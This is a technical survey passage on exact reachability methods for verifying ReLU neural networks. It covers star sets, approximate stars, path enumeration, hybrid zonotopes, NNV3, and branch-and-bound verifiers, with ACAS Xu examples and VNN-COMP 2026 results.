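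Hard cases do not require very precisely chosen weights. Soltanalian adds a little random noise to every weight and bias and shows that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, there is still no exact verifier whose expected running time is polynomial for every starting network.

None of this proves that a particular trained network is hard to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no such claim about typical ones. A verifier also doesn't have to try all 2ᴺ patterns. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, note that a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons has on the order of n^(kd) regions. For fixed d and k, enumerating them takes time polynomial in n. They also prove that this is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming that certain logic problems need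 exponential time. But polynomial time can still be far too long. For ACAS Xu with all five inputs free, n^(kd) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

### Deciding one property and listing the whole set

ExactReach lists the whole reachable set, which is more demanding than answering the kind of yes-or-no question that NP-completeness concerns. The list of polytopes can be exponentially long even when the yes-or-no question is easy.

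A modified folding network shows this. If each layer has a third ReLU that carries the input x through unchanged, and the network outputs x together with the result of the ten folds, the reachable set is a zigzag line with 1,024 straight segments. No convex set inside it can extend around a corner, so any exact description as a union of polytopes needs at least 1,024 of them. Each extra layer of three ReLUs doubles that number. Even if P = NP, the program would still have to write out the whole list. Yet it is easy to prove that the second output never exceeds 1, because t never does.

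The word "reachability" can obscure this difference, because Isac and colleagues use it for finding the largest and smallest values of a single output. They show that verification problems with linear conditions reduce to this problem. Those two values don't describe the shape of a reachable set with several outputs.

A verifier that only has to decide one property can stop at the first violation, or rule out many pieces at once with a rough bound. The survey's ExactReach computes the complete list of polytopes before it checks any of them, so it does the same work whether the network is safe or the first polytope violates the property. That work is more worthwhile if the user has many specifications for the same input set, because the program can reuse the list for each of them.

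## Star sets and other exact representations

ExactReach has to convert each polytope to a list of vertices before it can apply an affine map, which is impractical when the input has many dimensions. Star sets describe the same reachable set exactly without this conversion. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially, but each piece takes much less computation to process and includes a record of the inputs that produced it.

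### How a star set works

A star set contains all the points

x = c + Vα with Pα ≤ q.

Here c is the centre, the columns of V are basis vectors, and the inequalities Pα ≤ q confine the coefficients α to a polytope. The matrix P is unrelated to ExactReach's projection P_h. An input polytope Px ≤ q is a star with c equal to zero and V equal to the identity matrix, so that α is the input. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) adapted star sets to neural networks from earlier work on large linear systems.

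Applying a layer's weights and biases to a star gives

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The program multiplies the centre c and V by W, adds b to the centre, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. For an image with 784 free pixels, the star has 1,568 inequalities, and the affine map is an ordinary matrix multiplication.

Splitting on a ReLU is just as simple. Neuron i has the value cᵢ + vᵢα before the ReLU, where vᵢ is the i-th row of V. The "on" piece gets the inequality cᵢ + vᵢα ≥ 0. The "off" piece gets the opposite inequality, and the program sets cᵢ and vᵢ to zero there. α has one entry per network input, however wide the layers are, so the LPs have few variables when the network has few inputs.

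The star algorithm handles one neuron at a time. It solves two linear programs (LPs) to find the smallest and largest values the neuron can have, and splits the star only if that range includes both positive and negative values. If a layer has 50 neurons and none needs splitting, the algorithm solves 100 LPs and returns one star instead of testing every activation pattern.

The pseudocode in the star-set paper computes these ranges only once per layer, before any splitting. For m switching neurons it would return 2ᵐ stars, many of them empty, so a working program must also discard empty stars as it runs.

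### Tracing outputs back to inputs

In the earlier two-neuron example, the affine map gives a star with centre (0, −1) and V = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. Both coefficients lie between −1 and 1. Splitting on each neuron in turn gives four stars.

| First neuron | Second neuron | New inequalities | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1 | (α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂ − 1) |
| on | off | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 1 | (α₁ + α₂, 0) |
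| off | on | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1 | (0, α₁ − α₂ − 1) |
| off | off | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 1 | (0, 0) |

Suppose we want every input that gives z₁ ≥ 1.5. The two stars with the first neuron off have z₁ = 0, and the star with both neurons on has z₁ ≤ 1, so only the star in the second row remains. Adding α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5 to its inequalities confines α to the triangle with corners (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). Since α is the input, this triangle is exactly the set of inputs we want.

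ExactReach finds the same outputs, the segment from (1.5, 0) to (2, 0), but its list doesn't record which inputs produced them. We can't recover the inputs from the segment alone, because almost every point on it comes from a whole line of inputs.

The same procedure works for any ReLU network. Tran and colleagues tried it on a network from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system, with a property they had altered so that the network violated it. The reachable set had 421 stars, and 60 of them overlapped the unsafe region. Computing the complete set of unsafe inputs from these stars took 0.99 seconds.

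### Speed on ACAS Xu

In the star-set paper's main experiment, exact stars proved safety for all 17 combinations tested of an ACAS Xu network and a safety property. They were on average 18.9 times faster than Reluplex, the complete verifier from the survey's benchmarks. They were also more than 70 times faster than a polytope method that, like the star method, splits on one neuron at a time.

The comparison with polytopes is fairly convincing because both methods ran on 90 cores of the same cloud server. The figure of 70 is a lower bound, since the polytope method hit its one-hour limit on seven problems. Stars were 36 to 80 times faster on the ten problems it finished.

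The comparison with Reluplex is weaker because Reluplex didn't use parallel computing. For one problem, Tran and colleagues also timed the star method on fewer cores. It took 790 seconds on one core and 80 on ten, while Reluplex took 653. So most of the advantage over Reluplex came from the extra cores. But the star method computed the whole reachable set, while Reluplex only decided whether one property held. Building the set took about 95% of the time, and checking it against the property took about 5%.

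### The approximate star

An approximate star avoids splitting altogether. When a neuron's value s ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the program adds a new coefficient z for the neuron's output, with three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

With the triangle relaxation, each layer returns one star, which has one more coefficient and three more inequalities for every neuron that can switch.

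In the two-neuron example, s₁ ranges from −2 to 2 and s₂ from −3 to 1, so the upper limits are z₁ ≤ (s₁ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (s₂ + 3)/4. At the input (0, 0), whose true output is (0, 0), the approximate star allows any output up to (1, 0.5), so it includes (0.9, 0.4), the unreachable point that caused the convex hull's false alarm. The approximate star can be even looser than the hull because it relaxes each neuron separately. At the input (1, 0), it allows (1.5, 0.75), which the hull excludes.

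Approximate stars still proved 16 of the 17 ACAS Xu problems on a single core, on average 118 times faster than Reluplex. Zonotopes proved only five, and DeepPoly, which keeps just one lower and one upper bound for each neuron's output, proved six.

Those 17 problems were relatively easy for approximate stars. In *NNV*, a paper on the Matlab tool that implements both star methods, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested two properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. For each property, exact stars found 42 networks safe and three unsafe. Approximate stars proved only 29 safe for one property and 32 for the other, but took 71 seconds in total, compared with 1,841 for exact stars.

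It therefore makes sense to try the approximate method before the exact one. In the 2026 competition, NNV usually began by running the network on sampled inputs to look for a violation. If it found none, it tried increasingly tight over-approximations, then the exact method where feasible. For some benchmarks it went straight to the exact method.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared the exact and approximate methods on 20 instances of one ACAS Xu property, with a 15-minute limit for each. The exact method proved the property in eight instances, found violations in three and timed out on nine. The approximate method proved it in ten, found violations in three and left seven undecided, taking less than a second on average. It therefore proved the property in at least two instances where the exact method timed out.

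The nine timeouts are hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which exact stars handled all 45 networks in a total of 1,371 seconds for what appears to be the same property. The settings, such as the number of cores, may have differed.

### Faster ways to enumerate the pieces

Other exact methods list the same kind of pieces but store or search them differently.

**Parallel polytopes.** The polytope method in the comparison above came from an earlier paper by Tran and colleagues. They divided the polytopes among several cores and computed exact reachable sets for ACAS Xu networks as unions of tens to hundreds of polytopes. A mixed version groups the polytopes into a fixed number of boxes if the list gets too long, then continues with an over-approximation.

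**Path enumeration.** The tool nnenum uses star sets but spends much less time solving linear programs. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) tested each change to the method on 180 ACAS Xu problems, with a ten-minute limit per problem.

They first compared two search orders. Processing the stars layer by layer, as NNV does, solved about 90 problems. Following one star to the output before returning to the others solved about 120, mainly because the program could stop as soon as it found a violation.

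Next, they enclosed each star in a zonotope. Finding a neuron's range on a zonotope takes only a sum, so the program needs an LP only if that range includes both positive and negative values. The program also carries one actual point through the network with each star. If the neuron's value at that point is positive, the program has to check only the lower end of the range. These two changes brought the total solved to about 145. With some further improvements and 12 threads, nnenum solved all 180 on a laptop.

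On one of the other ACAS Xu properties, nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576. Both explored 338,600 paths, so nnenum was faster only because it did less work on each path. That only helps if the number of paths is manageable. For a property that covered the entire input space, nnenum took 5,948 seconds and explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, store each polytope as a face lattice, which records all its faces, from vertices and edges upwards, and which faces contain which. The program can tell whether a neuron splits the polytope by checking the neuron's sign at each vertex, without solving an LP. If the neuron does split the polytope, the lattice shows which faces the cut crosses and how the new faces fit together. Each polytope also keeps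 its input region and affine map, so unsafe outputs can be traced back to inputs, as with stars. They report that the method was faster than Reluplex, Marabou (Reluplex's successor) and NNV on benchmarks that included ACAS Xu.

It suits networks with few inputs. A cube in d dimensions has 3ᵈ faces, counting the cube itself, so five free inputs give 243 faces and 784 pixels give about 10³⁷⁴.

**Reachable Polyhedral Marching**, a 2021 method by Joseph Vincent and Mac Schwager, explores the input space instead of going through the network layer by layer. It starts with one input and finds the polytope of inputs that share its activation pattern. It then solves LPs to identify the polytope's sides and crosses them into neighbouring polytopes, which have different patterns. It continues until it has visited every polytope in the input set.

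On each polytope, the network is a known affine map y = Ax + b, so the inputs there that lead to an unsafe region Cy ≤ d are those with C(Ax + b) ≤ d. On ACAS Xu, Vincent and Schwager found violations many times faster than the fastest earlier method, but when there were none, they took about twice as long to prove it.

### Storing the whole union at once

Hybrid zonotopes represent the entire union as one object, without listing its pieces. They do this with binary variables, which can take only two values. Suppose a neuron's value s ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, and let δ be 0 or 1. The inequalities

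z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ and z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

force z = s when δ is 1 and z = 0 when δ is 0. Together they describe the ReLU exactly. A hybrid zonotope encodes the same conditions in a slightly different form, and each combination of binary values selects one piece of the union.

Joshua Ortiz and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hybrid zonotope can represent a ReLU network exactly, and that the number of binary variables grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The folding network from the previous section has a reachable set that is a zigzag of 1,024 segments, but it needs ten binary variables because only one neuron in each of its ten layers switches between active and inactive.

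Hybrid zonotopes avoid storing a long list of polytopes, but checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe region still requires solving a mixed integer program. Verification remains NP-complete, and in the worst case the solver may have to try a large share of the combinations of binary values.

### NNV3

The 2026 version of NNV extends star sets to images, videos and data attached to a graph. In Tumlin and colleagues' general definition, the centre and basis vectors can be any of these, and the coefficients still lie in a polytope. An affine layer acts on the centre and basis vectors as before.

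One extension, ModelStar, lets the weights vary within given intervals, for example to allow for rounding when someone compresses a network. If only one layer's weights vary and the input is a single point, ModelStar computes the exact set of values that layer can produce; otherwise it computes an over-approximation. With weights in one layer varying by 0.2%, ModelStar proved that a digit classifier kept the right label for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

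NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for the other methods. It runs the network on sampled inputs and uses the results to build a set that should contain nearly all outputs. In a test on an object detector, Tumlin and colleagues chose the sample size so that, with 99.9% confidence, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output in the set. Each property took about two minutes to check. But the set can miss rare outputs, including unsafe ones, so the result is weaker than a proof from an exact set or an over-approximation.

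### Branch and bound

The strongest current verifiers don't build the reachable set. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, bounds the outputs and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose, an approach called branch and bound. One way to split is to fix a neuron as on or off.

The two-neuron example shows how this saves work. We split on the second neuron to check the unsafe region z₁ ≥ 0.9 and z₂ ≥ 0.4, for which the triangle relaxation gave a false alarm.

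- If it is off, z₂ = 0, so the output is safe.
- If it is on, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. Now s₁ ranges only from −1 to 1, and the relaxation tightens to z₁ ≤ (s₁ + 1)/2. An unsafe output would need x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.8 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.4. Adding these gives x₁ ≥ 1.1, which is outside the input square.

The proof needs two cases instead of four, and never determines whether the first neuron is on.

The saving can be much larger when the unsafe region is far away. One ACAS Xu property forbids one output from exceeding 1,500, but on one of the networks that output never reaches 1. A rough bound proves the property immediately, while path enumeration still explores every path. Bak and colleagues found that nnenum performed clearly worse on this property than Neurify, a verifier that over-approximates and splits only where necessary. On the harder properties, nnenum was generally faster once a problem took more than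 about two seconds.

Six years later, bound propagation was well ahead. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points, NNV fifth with 1,149.5 and nnenum eleventh with 489.3. The ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 instances, each with a 116-second limit. The table includes SuperSimple, a baseline that looks for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits.

| Tool | Overall place | Properties proved (of 139) | Violations found (of 47) | Penalties |
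|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| NNV | 5 | 130 | 47 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 54 | 38 | 0 |
| nnenum | 11 | 139 | 44 | 1 |

SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so its 54 proofs suggest how much of the benchmark can be proved with simple bounds. Most of the other 85 probably needed splitting.

On ACAS Xu, nnenum proved as many properties as the winner, though often more slowly. In one instance, α,β-CROWN took 2.3 seconds, NNV 38 and nnenum 61.5. Hardware may explain some of that difference, since α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU, while NNV and nnenum did their star computations on CPUs.

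The overall ranking depends on much more than the quality of exact reachability. Each of the 24 benchmarks in the main track was worth up to 100 points, and nnenum took part in only 13, by Ladner and colleagues' count. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, nnenum solved 841 of 1,080 instances, but 54 penalties reduced its score to 2.9 out of 100. NNV's score also reflects its use of sampling, over-approximation and the probabilistic mode.

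The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,278.6. It also uses star sets, which it combines with zonotopes, bound propagation, mixed integer programming and branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Entrants earned points only for deciding whether individual properties held, not for computing a complete reachable set.
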